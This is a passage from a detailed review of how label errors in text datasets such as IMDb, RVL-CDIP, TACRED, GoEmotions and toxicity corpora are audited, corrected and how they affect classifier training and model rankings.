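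Carelessness probably explains some of this, but even the better-screened workers hired by Chong and colleagues did not reach a majority on most of the IMDb reviews that the study counted as errors.

Another explanation is that the labels came from the texts' authors rather than from annotators. An IMDb review is labeled positive if its author gave the film at least 7 out of 10, and negative if the author gave it 4 or less. The Amazon labels are the customers' own star ratings, and a 20 Newsgroups label is the name of the discussion group where the author posted the message. Under the IMDb rule, a lukewarm review with a score of 7 has the correct label, however it reads. The crowd workers were judging whether a reader could infer the score from the text. Their judgments are useful for assessing a test set, because a classifier also has only the text, but they don't identify annotators' mistakes.

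Two of the three auditors list an affiliation with Cleanlab, a company that shares its name with the confident learning software they used. They had some interest in a striking result, though they also put the errors online for anyone to inspect.

### Reading every page of a collection

Larson and Leach avoided the problem of unflagged items by having people check every page of RVL-CDIP. The dataset consists of 400,000 scanned pages from the files of American tobacco companies, in 16 categories such as letter, memo, invoice and résumé. Some classifiers treat each page as an image, and others use text extracted from it. Seven undergraduate volunteers checked the pages over about two years, in batches of 1,000 with the same label. The project lead reviewed every page that a volunteer rejected or doubted, but only a sample of those they accepted, so the audit probably missed some errors.

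The creators of RVL-CDIP never published definitions of its categories, so the auditors read 1,000 pages from each category and wrote their own. Bank checks, for example, made up 8.8% of the pages labelled "budget" and 3.8% of those labelled "invoice". The new criteria therefore assign checks to "budget", so every check labelled "invoice" counts as an error. This choice is reasonable, but it means that the audit measured departures from rules that the original labellers never had, and some of the errors it counted are closer to annotation inconsistency.

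About 10.5% of the labels failed the criteria. Nearly half of these were on pages that fit none of the 16 categories (5.17% of all pages), such as a placeholder for an image that is not available online. Another 3.84% of pages belong in a different category, and 1.49% fit two or more categories. As with the film reviews, only a minority of the errors have a correction.

Error rates vary widely by category, at 31.3% for letters and 1.5% for résumés. Of the letters the auditors recategorized, 84% became memos, and the auditors describe the boundary between the two in their criteria as frequently unclear. The annotators reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74 on a sample of 1,500 pages from five categories. This is good agreement, but annotators could still disagree about a category like "letter".

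The same team had estimated the error rate in 2023 from a random sample of 16,000 training pages. That sample gave 8.1%, not counting pages that fit several categories, while the full review of the training pages gave 9.0%. Chance alone would account for a gap of about 0.4 points. Larson and Leach suggest that people who read a whole category see more borderline pages, and that some patterns are noticeable only after reading many pages. For instance, press releases appear under both "news article" and "presentation", and the annotators noticed that they were more common under "presentation" only after reading many pages from both categories.

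### Four error rates for one dataset

TACRED contains 106,264 sentences for relation extraction, the task of identifying how two people, organisations or other things in a sentence are related. Each sentence has two marked phrases and a label such as "city of birth" or "employee of". About four fifths are labelled "no relation". Crowd workers chose the labels, and when its creators checked 300 random sentences, they judged 6.7% of the labels wrong.

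Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020), in *TACRED Revisited*, chose sentences by difficulty instead. They ran 49 models on the test set and picked the 1,923 sentences that at least half of the models got wrong. Trained linguists relabelled these, along with a control group of 427 sentences that at least 39 models got right. They changed 49.9% of the labels in the hard group and 8.9% in the control group. In one typical mistake, a man was labelled a resident of Havana because the police had arrested him at its airport.

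The two groups together contain 998 changed labels, or 6.4% of the test set, which is a lower bound on the share of wrong labels. Applying the control rate to the remaining sentences would give a total of about 14%, but this estimate is unreliable because the control group contains up to 20 sentences for each relation and hardly any labelled "no relation". Ranking sentences by the models' failures also tends to miss label errors that the models had learned to repeat.

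*Re-TACRED* (Stoica, Platanios and Poczos, 2021) had crowd workers relabel the whole TACRED dataset. Workers had to get a perfect score on a test first, and one sentence in five had a known answer, to catch anyone who later stopped trying. The new labels differed from the originals on 23.9% of the sentences. Agreement among annotators, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.77 for the new labels and 0.54 for the originals.

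Part of that 23.9% comes from changed definitions, because a label could be right under the old definitions and count as wrong under the new ones. The researchers merged some relations that are hard to tell apart from a single sentence, and widened "city of headquarters" to include any city where an organisation has a branch. They also created an "identity" relation for sentences in which a name and a pronoun refer to the same person, which make up nearly 10% of the dataset. They removed about 13,700 sentences that they considered ambiguous, many of which had phrases marked in the wrong place.

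Audits can judge the same label differently because their annotation rules differ. The linguists working with Alt and colleagues held that sentences like "He is a native of Potomac" support both "city of birth" and "city of residence", while Stoica and colleagues ruled that "native" indicates only birth. An original label of "city of residence" is therefore incomplete in the first audit and wrong in the second.

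### Repair records

In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict, from a technician's written report, which part of a cockpit display a workshop had replaced. The labels came from GE Aerospace's parts transactions, not from anyone's reading of the reports. GE maintenance engineers reviewed only the 168 repairs that the classifier got wrong, out of a test set of 1,279.

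The reviewers attributed 35 of the 168 apparent mistakes to the classifier and 126, or three quarters, to records in which the report and the parts transaction did not match. The other seven had causes outside the available categories. However, the reviewers could see the classifier's prediction, which may have influenced them, and the study did not measure how often they agreed with one another.

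The 126 mismatches are about 10% of the test set, but this is not a label error rate, because nobody checked the repairs that the classifier got right. A mismatch may also mean that the technician's report was incomplete while the transaction, and therefore the label, was correct.

### Emotions

Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, found one of the highest error rates from a random sample of a text dataset. It took 1,000 random comments from GoEmotions, a Reddit collection labelled with 27 emotions, and asked its own workers whether each original label was reasonably accurate. They found strong errors in 308, or 30.8%, a figure also reported by The Next Web (2022). The sampling error is only about three percentage points either way. The checkers' standard is a larger source of uncertainty, since Surge published no agreement figure. Its post also promotes the company's labelling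 service.

Many of Surge's examples are convincing. The original annotators labelled "daaaaaamn girl!" as anger and a sarcastic remark about cold McDonald's food as love. They were native English speakers from India, and Surge argues that they missed American slang, politics and Reddit jokes. Other examples are weaker. Surge counts "neutral" as an error for a comment cheering on Kamala Harris's 2020 campaign, but that label is defensible because Demszky and colleagues had told annotators to choose "neutral" whenever they were not certain that the writer was expressing an emotion.

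Missing context caused some of the problems. The annotators saw each comment without the discussion it came from, so they could not know that a remark about a man's "traps" hiding the sun was a reply to a photograph of a bodybuilder. *Context Unlocks Emotions* (2023), which treats missing context as the main defect, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find comments that lacked context, then to write some and add it to them. This repairs the text but does not show whether the original label was a fair reading of what the annotators saw.

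Disagreements between annotators were much more common than errors. *Agree not to Disagree*, a blog post about the same dataset, reports that only 13.6% of the comments received exactly the same emotions from all their annotators. But annotators could choose several emotions, so it counted as a disagreement if one person added "amusement" to "joy".

In *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026), a recent language model reviewed 240 items, 80 each from the emotion datasets GoEmotions, XED and BRIGHTER. The review changed the labels of 31 training comments from GoEmotions, 21 from XED and 10 from BRIGHTER. Three quarters of the items were chosen because they already looked suspicious, so these counts cannot be turned into error rates.

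### Toxic comments and harmful conversations

Arhin and colleagues relabelled 100 random texts from each of three toxicity datasets under three rules. Under the strict rule, a text was offensive if it contained a word the annotator considered offensive. The relaxed rule also took account of meaning, so a text could be offensive without such a word or harmless with one. Under the group rule, annotators judged whether the text would be offensive if its author belonged to the group it mentions. The table gives the share of texts whose new majority label differed from the original.

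| Dataset | Relaxed rule | Group rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 20% | 22% | 23% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) | 14% | 16% | 46% |
| Jigsaw | 8% | 8% | 9% |

SBIC contains many jokes that insult a group without using a rude word, which probably explains why its rate more than triples under the strict rule. Jigsaw's low rates are weak evidence that its labels are accurate, because only 9 of the 100 comments were originally labeled offensive. An annotator who marked every comment harmless would also have differed from the original labels on 9%.

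Three of the relabellers labelled the SBIC texts twice, at least a week apart, and gave the same answer 89% of the time under the relaxed rule. Their answers changed nearly as often as the majority label differed from the original label.

Toxicity datasets are also used to train chatbots to avoid harmful replies, but checking large datasets by hand is expensive. Collecting ten judgements on each of the seven labels in Civil Comments, which contains about two million online comments, would cost roughly two million dollars. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a program instead. It converts each text into numbers that represent its content, finds the most similar texts, and compares their labels. A conversation labelled "safe" is suspicious if most of its closest neighbours are labelled "unsafe". The program also estimates the transition matrix from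 how often such labels clash, and uses it to set the number of texts to flag.

One audit of 11 datasets flagged between 2.2% and 15.1% of the labels in each as possible errors, with an average of 6.2%. Seven of the 11 datasets are separate labels from Civil Comments, so that collection weighs heavily in the average. Two sets of Anthropic conversations had the highest rates, at 15.1% and 12.4%.

One flagged conversation was a refusal to help someone hack Amazon, which an annotator had labelled unsafe, apparently by mistake. The program also changed the label on a comment that called an analogy silly and flawed from toxic to non-toxic, a case where readers could reasonably disagree. People did not check all of the program's flags, and in the 2021 audit workers confirmed only about half of the flags from confident learning. The program assumes that similar texts have the same true label, which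 seems doubtful for conversations, where the same question may get a refusal in one case and a helpful answer in another. Two of the researchers work for Docta.ai, the company behind the program.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

| Dataset | Labels counted as wrong | Texts checked | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.09% | 93 flagged texts | Five crowd workers per text |
| IMDb | 2.90% | 1,310 flagged texts | Five crowd workers per text |
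| Amazon reviews | 3.90% | 1,000 of the flagged texts | Five crowd workers per text |
| RVL-CDIP | 10.5% | All 400,000 pages | Seven students and the project lead |
| TACRED | 6.7% | 300 random sentences | The dataset's creators |
| TACRED, easy sentences | 8.9% | 427 that most models got right | Trained linguists |
| TACRED, new definitions | 23.9% | Whole dataset, less removals | Screened crowd workers |
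| TACRED, hard sentences | 49.9% | 1,923 that most models got wrong | Trained linguists |
| GoEmotions | 30.8% | 1,000 random comments | Workers of a labelling company |
| HateXplain | 20% to 23% | 100 random texts | Five researchers |
| SBIC | 14% to 46% | 100 random texts | Researchers |
| Jigsaw | 8% to 9% | 100 random texts | Five researchers |
| Civil Comments, seven labels | 2.2% to 5.7% | All, by program | Not fully checked by people |
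| Chatbot conversations, four datasets | 4.5% to 15.1% | All, by program | Not fully checked by people |

TACRED could rank near the top or the bottom, depending on which of its four rates one uses. The rates in the first three rows are lower bounds, while the rate for the hard TACRED sentences is far higher than the rate for the whole dataset. The number of categories also matters, because a checker choosing among 28 labels has more ways to differ from the original label than one choosing between two.

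Arhin and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison, using random samples and having largely the same people apply the same rules to each dataset. Even so, which dataset has more wrong labels can depend on the rule. HateXplain has more than SBIC under the relaxed rule but half as many under the strict one.

### From an error rate to harm

An audit estimates how common wrong labels are, but researchers must also examine the classifier to find out how much those labels harm it. The easiest effect to measure is on test scores. When Alt and colleagues rescored the same 49 models against corrected TACRED test labels, the average F1 rose from 62.1 to 70.1.

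Wrong test labels can also make a less accurate model look better. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image classifiers on 1,428 ImageNet pictures whose labels the crowd workers had corrected. NASNet-large, a big network, matched the original wrong label on 19.6% of them, more than any other model, and the corrected label on 66.3%. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, matched the wrong label on 6.5% and the corrected label on 82.4%, the highest share of any model. Larger models tended to reproduce more of the label errors. Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking over the whole test set, because these pictures made up only 2.9% of it, but the researchers calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share reached about 9%. They showed this only for images and did not establish why it happens.

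Classifiers trained on the document dataset RVL-CDIP appear to reproduce its labeling errors. The best reported classifier agrees with 98.8% of the test labels. If 10.5% of those labels are wrong, it must reproduce almost nine tenths of the wrong ones. Copies of test pages in the training set could account for some of this, but Larson and Leach found such copies for only 28% of the test pages with wrong or doubtful labels. They also trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and each one classified all 54 "image not available" pages in the test set as advertisements, the most common label for that page.

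*An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction* (2021) tested a model on TACRED that receives the types of the two marked phrases, such as person or city, along with the sentence. Adding the types improved the score more on the original test set than on the sentences whose labels Re-TACRED had left unchanged. The paper suggests that some annotators chose a relation from the two phrases without reading the whole sentence. A model that takes the same shortcut would then score higher on the original test set.

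The effect of wrong training labels is harder to infer from an audit because it depends on which texts are mislabeled, as in the dialect-word example. About one in eight of the RVL-CDIP pages that the auditors judged to be memos had the label "letter", while few letters had the label "memo". If the mislabeled memos were a random sample of all memos, the formula for class-dependent noise would put the threshold for calling a page a memo at about 0.56 instead of 0.50, a small change. But if they were mainly memos that open with "Dear", a classifier could learn to label all such memos as letters.

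## What happens when the errors are corrected

The most direct way to measure the harm done by wrong labels is to correct them and compare the classifier's scores before and after. Researchers can correct the training labels and retrain the classifier to measure how much the errors damaged it. They can also correct the test labels and rescore the classifier's existing predictions to measure how much the errors distorted its score.

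Checking every suspect label in a large training set by hand is expensive, so developers often handle them automatically. They start from a list of suspect labels, usually produced by the kind of detector that auditors use, and either filter, which means deleting the suspect texts, or flip, which means giving each text the label the detector suggests.

### Filtering, flipping and random removal

In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 comments with two possible labels, 80 comments are mislabeled. A detector flags 100 comments, and 60 of those are mislabeled.

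| Treatment | Comments left | Wrong labels left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% |
| Filter the flagged comments | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Flip the flagged comments | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% |
| Filter 100 random comments | 900 | 72 | 8.0% |
| Flip 100 random comments | 1,000 | 164 | 16.4% |

Flipping the flagged labels corrects 60 of them but introduces errors in the 40 that were already right. With two possible labels, flipping reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the flags are correct. Filtering out the flagged comments leaves fewer errors than flipping, but it discards data, including 40 correctly labeled comments that were probably among the harder ones.

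Removing the same number of random texts is a control for filtering, because a smaller training set usually lowers the score and any retraining changes it a little by chance. If deleting the flagged texts works better than deleting random ones, the detector has found texts that are worse than average. Whether the filtering is worthwhile depends on how the result compares with training on the unfiltered dataset.

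Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data filtering methods for training language models*, report a case where the two comparisons give conflicting results. They fine-tuned a Russian version of BERT on three datasets, filtered each dataset with confident learning, and trained again. The scores are macro F1, the unweighted average of each class's F1 score.

| Dataset | Training texts | Share removed | Untouched | Filtered | Random removal |
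|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in forum posts | 49,123 | 3.75% | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.933 |
| Acceptable or faulty sentences | 8,524 | 18.4% | 0.664 | 0.626 | 0.610 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2,337 | 35.5% | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.523 |

On the second dataset, filtering beat random removal but did worse than no filtering. Of the 1,567 sentences removed, 1,289 were labeled "unacceptable", the rarer class, so the classifier lost a large part of the examples it most needed. Filtering raised the score only on the smallest dataset. That gain of 0.013, or roughly four more right answers, comes from a single run on about 290 test items, so it could easily be chance. The second method, which flags texts whose label stays improbable through ten epochs of training, never beat training on the unfiltered data.

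Removing mislabeled examples can raise accuracy substantially when noise is heavy. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested a filter that does this in 22 noisy settings, some of them with image classifiers. Accuracy rose in every setting, by 11.5 points on average, and by 28 to 47 points with 60% uniform noise. Removing the same number of examples at random changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points, so nearly all of the gain came from which examples the filter chose. On clean labels, the filter removed at most 1.2% of the examples and hardly changed the score.

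*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) found no filter that improved a model for predicting which apps would disappear from Google's app store. Only 7,598 of 870,514 apps, under 1% of the data, were flagged as suspected errors by all three detectors, and removing them barely changed performance. Removing the much larger group that one detector flagged made the model clearly worse. The paper adds that the test labels have the same errors as the training labels, which can hide an improvement.

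### Language models as detectors

Nahum and colleagues tested both retraining and rescoring. Their audit of chatbot replies was part of a larger study, revised in 2025, that covers four datasets labeled for whether a generated text is consistent with a source text. In one item, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the chatbot replies, "She is the nominee in 2016." The experts changed the original label, which was "inconsistent".

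The researchers drew up to 1,000 items from each dataset and set aside 160 of them for testing. Two language models, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2, judged every item under four differently worded prompts, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities. Two of the researchers, acting as experts, then relabelled the test items on which the averaged prediction differed from the original label. They worked separately and in random order, without seeing the original label or the models' prediction, and then discussed their disagreements.

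| Dataset | Ensemble disagreed with the label | Experts found the label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| Chatbot replies | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| Claims checked against Wikipedia | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

The ensemble disputed 182 of the 640 test labels. The experts overturned 84 of these, so the original label was right in more than half of the disputes. When the ensemble gave its own answer a probability above 95%, however, over two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

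No expert checked the training labels. Nahum and colleagues filtered or flipped the ones that conflicted with the ensemble's confident predictions, then fine-tuned DeBERTa with five random seeds. They did the same with a version of DeBERTa already trained on the related task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, which they call the NLI model. Performance rose by up to 4%. The gain grew as they limited the changes to the ensemble's most confident predictions, and at high confidence flipping did better than filtering. When they changed random items instead, flipping did more damage than filtering. Both results fit the arithmetic of the invented example, since flipping needs mostly correct flags but keeps all the data, which matters when each dataset supplies at most 840 items. The measured gain may be somewhat too high, because they used the same ensemble to choose which training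 labels to change and which test labels the experts would review.

They measured performance by ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A model scores how likely each item is to be consistent, and ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen consistent item scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing, and it does not depend on the cut-off the developer chooses for calling an item consistent.

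### Rescoring nine models

Nahum and colleagues then scored nine models on the 640 test items, using both the original and the corrected labels. The language models answered from a prompt alone, while DeBERTa and the NLI model had been trained on the uncorrected training labels.

| Model | ROC AUC, original | ROC AUC, corrected | Rank | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
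| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| NLI model | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1 to 2 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| PaLM2 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 6 to 3 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.91 | 4 to 4 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.91 | 5 to 5 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 7 to 6 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 8 to 7 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DeBERTa | 0.84 | 0.80 | 2 to 8 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 9 to 9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

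They conclude that language models are better at this task than the flawed labels had suggested. That is probably true, but the method itself produces part of the measured improvement.

The experts reviewed only the labels that the ensemble disagreed with, so their corrections could raise the ensemble's agreement with the labels but not lower it. By the published percentages, the ensemble agreed with 458 of the 640 original labels (72%) and 542 of the corrected ones (85%). The ensemble consists of GPT-4 and PaLM2, which are also two of the nine models compared, and they rose to first and third place after the corrections.

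The size of this effect depends on how many of the 458 agreed labels are wrong, which two other audits can help estimate roughly. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used statistics from educational testing to flag suspect items in language model benchmarks, and found that 3% of the unflagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 81% of the flagged ones. In TACRED, linguists changed 8.9% of the labels on sentences that most models had got right. If 3% of the agreed labels were wrong, the ensemble would lose 14 answers now counted as right after a full review, and its agreement would rise to 83% instead of 85%. At 8.9%, it would lose 41 and rise only to 78%. If these rates apply here, the true gain is 7 to 11 points instead of 13.

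Some evidence supports the higher rate. When the two experts discussed their differences, 69% of the changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one had noticed a discrepancy the other had missed. If an original annotator and a language model both missed the same discrepancy, nobody would have looked at the item again.

The models outside the ensemble are better evidence because they were not used to choose which labels to review. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and both versions of Mistral gained 0.09 to 0.11 in ROC AUC. Language models tend to make similar mistakes, so these models also benefit from the unreviewed items, though probably by less.

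DeBERTa fell from second place to eighth largely because other models improved. Its score dropped by only 0.04, while seven others gained at least 0.09, and most of those had started just below it. By accuracy, it fell from second to sixth. The winner is also different by accuracy, with the NLI model, another small fine-tuned classifier, staying in first place ahead of GPT-4.

Nahum and colleagues suggest that DeBERTa's small loss arose because it had learned from its training labels to label too few texts as consistent. On test items whose original label was wrong, 58% were in fact consistent, but DeBERTa called only 36% of them consistent, about the same share as on the rest of the test set. We would expect this pattern from a classifier that had learned the annotators' bias and was then scored against test labels with the same bias. The one-sided review may also account for some of the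 loss. If DeBERTa was right on an item where both the original label and the ensemble were wrong, it got no credit under either set of labels.

Another part of the study avoids the gap in the review. SummEval contains 1,600 machine-written summaries, each rated by both crowd workers and experts from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency. Nahum and colleagues treated the crowd's median rating as the original label and used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the ensemble. When the ensemble and the crowd differed by more than one point, the experts were usually closer to the ensemble, even when its confidence was low. This is evidence that language models can detect poor crowd labels, but it does not measure how much correcting those labels would raise a model's score.

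### Death investigation records

Errors in some datasets matter outside machine learning. The US National Violent Death Reporting System collects two narratives about each suicide, one from the coroner or medical examiner and one from the police. Trained abstractors read them and record whether the person had certain crises in the two weeks before the death. Public health agencies use these records to plan prevention, but a second abstractor checks only 5% of them.

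*Uncovering Misattributed Suicide Causes through Annotation Inconsistency Detection in Death Investigation Notes* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examined 267,804 suicides recorded between 2003 and 2020. It studied three labels, for family relationship, mental health and physical health crises. The classifier was BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text.

They first looked for signs that states label differently. For each state, they trained the classifier on two sets of the same size, one with records only from other states and one that also included the state's own. If a state applies the coding manual in its own way, including its records should improve the classifier's performance on that state's test records and worsen it on other states'.

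| Crisis | States whose own score rose | States where the score on other states fell |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 36 of 43 | 30 of 43 |
| Family relationship | 13 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Mental health | 13 of 39 | 17 of 39 |

Training on a state's own records raised F1 by an average of 5.4% on that state and lowered it by 1.1% on the others, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence of inconsistent labelling. The number of states that improved supports this only for physical health. If a state's own records made no difference, about half of the scores would rise by chance, but only a third did for the other two crises. Even the physical health gains could arise because coroners and police in one state describe similar deaths in similar words. A classifier would then gain from local examples even if abstractors nationwide labelled alike.

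The search for individual errors gave firmer results. For Ohio and Colorado, Wang and colleagues mixed the state's records with others and predicted each label by cross-validation five times. They flagged a label as suspect if the prediction contradicted it every time. In Ohio they flagged 159 of 1,077 family-crisis labels (14.8%), 324 of 2,328 physical health labels (13.9%) and 143 of 9,654 mental health labels (1.5%). One of the paper's tables swaps the family and physical health counts, but its breakdown of the family label by age (250 young people and 827 adults) confirms the figures given here.

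They then removed the suspect records from the training data, retrained the classifier, and tested it on other states. Across the two states and three crises, F1 rose by 0.022 on average, compared with 0.010 when they removed the same number of random records. Random removal should not improve a classifier, so its gain may be mostly chance variation between runs, or it may come from reducing the weight of one state's records in a test on other states. Either way, the detector accounts for only about half of the gain from targeted removal. Targeted removal did better than random removal in all six comparisons.

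Two annotators trained on the coding manual reviewed the 159 suspect family-crisis labels from Ohio. They agreed closely (kappa = 0.89) and confirmed that 89 labels were wrong. In 87 of these, the abstractor had not recorded a family crisis that the narratives described, and in the other two, the abstractor had recorded a crisis that was not there. The remaining 70 labels were correct, so automatically flipping all 159 would have fixed 89 errors but introduced 70 new ones.

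With the corrected Ohio labels in the training data, F1 on other states rose from 0.691 to 0.733, about twice the gain from deleting the suspect records. On Ohio's own test records, it rose from 0.679 to 0.714. The result for other states is more convincing because the annotators had changed none of the labels there. It still lacks a control, such as a run that changes the same number of randomly chosen labels from "no crisis" to "crisis".

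The corrections raised the number of positive labels in the 1,077 Ohio records from 470 to 555. The abstractors had missed at least 15.7% of the crises and wrongly recorded a crisis in at least 0.4% of the cases without one. The true miss rate is probably higher, since nobody reviewed the 918 labels that the detector did not flag. According to the formula for class-dependent noise, this imbalance should make a classifier more likely to miss crises. If the errors were random within each class, a classifier trained on the original labels would report a crisis only when its true probability exceeded 0.59 instead of 0.50.

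Wang and colleagues also asked whether the errors distort comparisons between groups of people. They calculated odds ratios, which divide the odds of a crisis label in one group by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. In Colorado, the odds ratio for a mental health crisis among young people compared with adults was 0.89 with the original labels, 0.65 after deleting the suspected errors, and 0.88 after random deletion. The researchers take differences like this as a sign that their detector is needed.

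The intervals around the estimates are too wide to support that. The 95% interval for young people in Colorado runs from 0.59 to 1.33 before the deletion and from 0.31 to 1.36 after it. For Black people compared with white people, the ratio fell from 0.68 to 0.51, but the interval widened from 0.49–0.93 to 0.07–3.70. The deletion removed only two of the 199 Black people in the data, so the estimate depends on very few cases.

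In the Ohio data, the detector flagged 13.6% of family-crisis labels for young people and 15.1% for adults, 12.6% for Black people and 15.0% for white people, and 17.4% for women and 13.7% for men. Differences of this size could be due to chance. The flagged labels are only suspected errors, and the study does not break down the 89 confirmed errors by group. It is still unclear whether abstractors miss family crises more often for some groups than for others.

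### Retraining and rescoring on TACRED

The TACRED relation extraction dataset is the best one for separating the harm label errors do to a classifier from the harm they do to its measured score, because Stoica and colleagues relabelled both the training and the test sentences. They trained PA-LSTM, C-GCN and SpanBERT on the old labels and again on the new ones, then tested each version on both the old and the new test labels. PA-LSTM and C-GCN are older networks for relation extraction, and SpanBERT is a variant of BERT that learned by predicting missing phrases. This table of F1 scores covers only the relations whose definitions did not change.

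| Model | Old training, old test | Old training, new test | New training, old test | New training, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-LSTM | 72.3 | 74.8 | 65.9 | 77.6 |
| C-GCN | 72.6 | 74.8 | 69.5 | 79.6 |
| SpanBERT | 75.0 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 84.9 |

Rescoring SpanBERT on the new test labels raised its F1 by 3.9 points, and retraining it on the new training labels added another 6.0. For PA-LSTM, the two gains were 2.5 and 2.8 points.

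In the column for new training and old test labels, every model scored 2.8 to 6.4 points lower than the same model trained on the old labels. A team that cleaned its training data but kept its old test set would conclude that the cleaning had done harm. Three quarters of the relabelled sentences had changed from "no relation" to some relation, so a retrained model finds relations that the old test labels do not contain. The retrained SpanBERT had higher recall on the old test set than the original version, but its precision dropped from 74.7 to 66.3.

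The models gained 13.2 to 15.6 points when the relations with new definitions were included, but much of that gain comes from the new definitions. On the redefined "identity" relation, PA-LSTM's F1 rose from 0 to 87.8. On the relations whose definitions did not change, the total gain was 5.3 points for PA-LSTM, 7.0 for C-GCN and 9.9 for SpanBERT.

Even these smaller figures reflect consistency as well as correctness. The same pool of crowd workers, following the same rules, labelled both the new training set and the new test set, so a model could score higher by learning their labelling habits. Dropping the ambiguous sentences probably also made the new test set easier.

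A study of word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, avoids the first of these problems. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, used recent language models to relabel the standard training corpus, then retrained three older systems without changing their design. The systems gained several F1 points on test sets that the project had not relabelled, so the improvement cannot come from the project introducing the same labelling habits into both the training and test sets.

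### When the ranking changes

Correcting a test set usually raises scores, but a developer choosing between models mainly needs to know whether their order changes. In the worst case for the leading model, it matched every label that was changed and its rival matches every replacement. With each correction, the leader loses one correct answer and the rival gains one, so if a share $c$ of the labels changes, a lead in accuracy of more than $2c$ cannot be reversed. The crowd workers in the 2021 audit agreed on a replacement for 0.7% of the IMDb test labels, so those corrections could not reverse a lead of more than about 1.4 percentage points. Nahum and colleagues changed 13% of their test labels, which could in principle reverse a lead of up to about 26 points.

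Actual changes are much smaller than the bound if the models gain about equally. Alt and colleagues compared four relation extraction models in detail on the original and revised TACRED test sets:

| Model | F1, original labels | F1, revised labels |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 59.5 | 66.5 |
| TRE | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| SpanBERT | 70.8 | 78.0 |
| KnowBERT | 71.5 | 79.3 |

All four models gained between 7.0 and 7.9 points, and their ranking stayed the same. SpanBERT overtook KnowBERT only when the researchers gave more weight to sentences that many other models had got wrong, which was a change to the scoring rather than to the labels. The gains are probably overstated, because the linguists mainly reviewed sentences that other models had got wrong. This affects the comparison between the four models less, since none of them was used to select the sentences.

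The three models that Stoica and colleagues tested also kept their overall order, but the order reversed on some parts of the dataset. On relations between two people, PA-LSTM led C-GCN by 10 points with the old labels, but C-GCN led by 1 point with the new ones. Someone using the old scores to choose a model for finding family ties would have picked PA-LSTM for an advantage it did not have with the new labels.

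Correcting labels can change the ranking of models whose scores are close. In the word sense study, the best language models score about 95% on a test set that three professional lexicographers had corrected, and the top three model families are statistically indistinguishable. At that level, there are about as many remaining wrong labels as model mistakes. The lexicographers changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no good answer, which is enough to reorder models that are a fraction of a point apart. On the hardest items, they reached a Fleiss's kappa of only 0.54, so a further review could change the order again.

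Rankings also change when the corrections affect models differently. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) rescored 16 programs that translate questions into database queries, after correcting the reference queries. On average, 16.4 of a program's answers went from wrong to right and 8.0 went from right to wrong, whereas the review by Nahum and colleagues only gave models credit. Twelve programs' scores rose and four fell, with changes from −7% to +31% of the original score, and the ranking changed substantially.

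Correcting the errors in a test set can lower a model's score most if the model has learned those errors. DeBERTa had learned some of them from training labels with the same bias. The audit based on educational testing found a more extreme case among reward models, which score chatbot answers during training. One reward model agreed with 78% of the labels that the audit had identified as wrong, while its peers agreed with 38%. It may have been trained on the benchmark itself, in which case the wrong labels had been raising its rank.

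## How labels differ with the annotator

The reviewers who corrected labels in the studies above were annotators too, and other reviewers might have corrected different labels. Researchers measure how much a label depends on the annotator by having different people label the same texts. Some disagreements come from accidental mistakes, but others come from lasting differences in how people judge, which a classifier can learn.

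### Asking the same person twice

Researchers can separate carelessness from lasting differences between annotators by giving people some of the same texts again after an interval. Two annotators with identical views who sometimes slip would disagree with each other about as often as each disagrees with their own earlier labels. So if people change 10% of their own labels but differ from one another on 20%, roughly half of the disagreement comes from inconsistency and the other half from stable differences.

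*Retweet communities reveal the main sources of hate speech* (2021) used this design on nearly 60,000 tweets, each labelled twice. For 90% of the tweets, the two labels came from different annotators, and for the other 10% they came from the same annotator. Different annotators chose the same label 79% of the time, with an alpha of 0.60. Annotators agreed with themselves consistently more than with one another, but far from perfectly. Some of the disagreement between annotators therefore came from individuals labelling inconsistently, and some came from differences between annotators.

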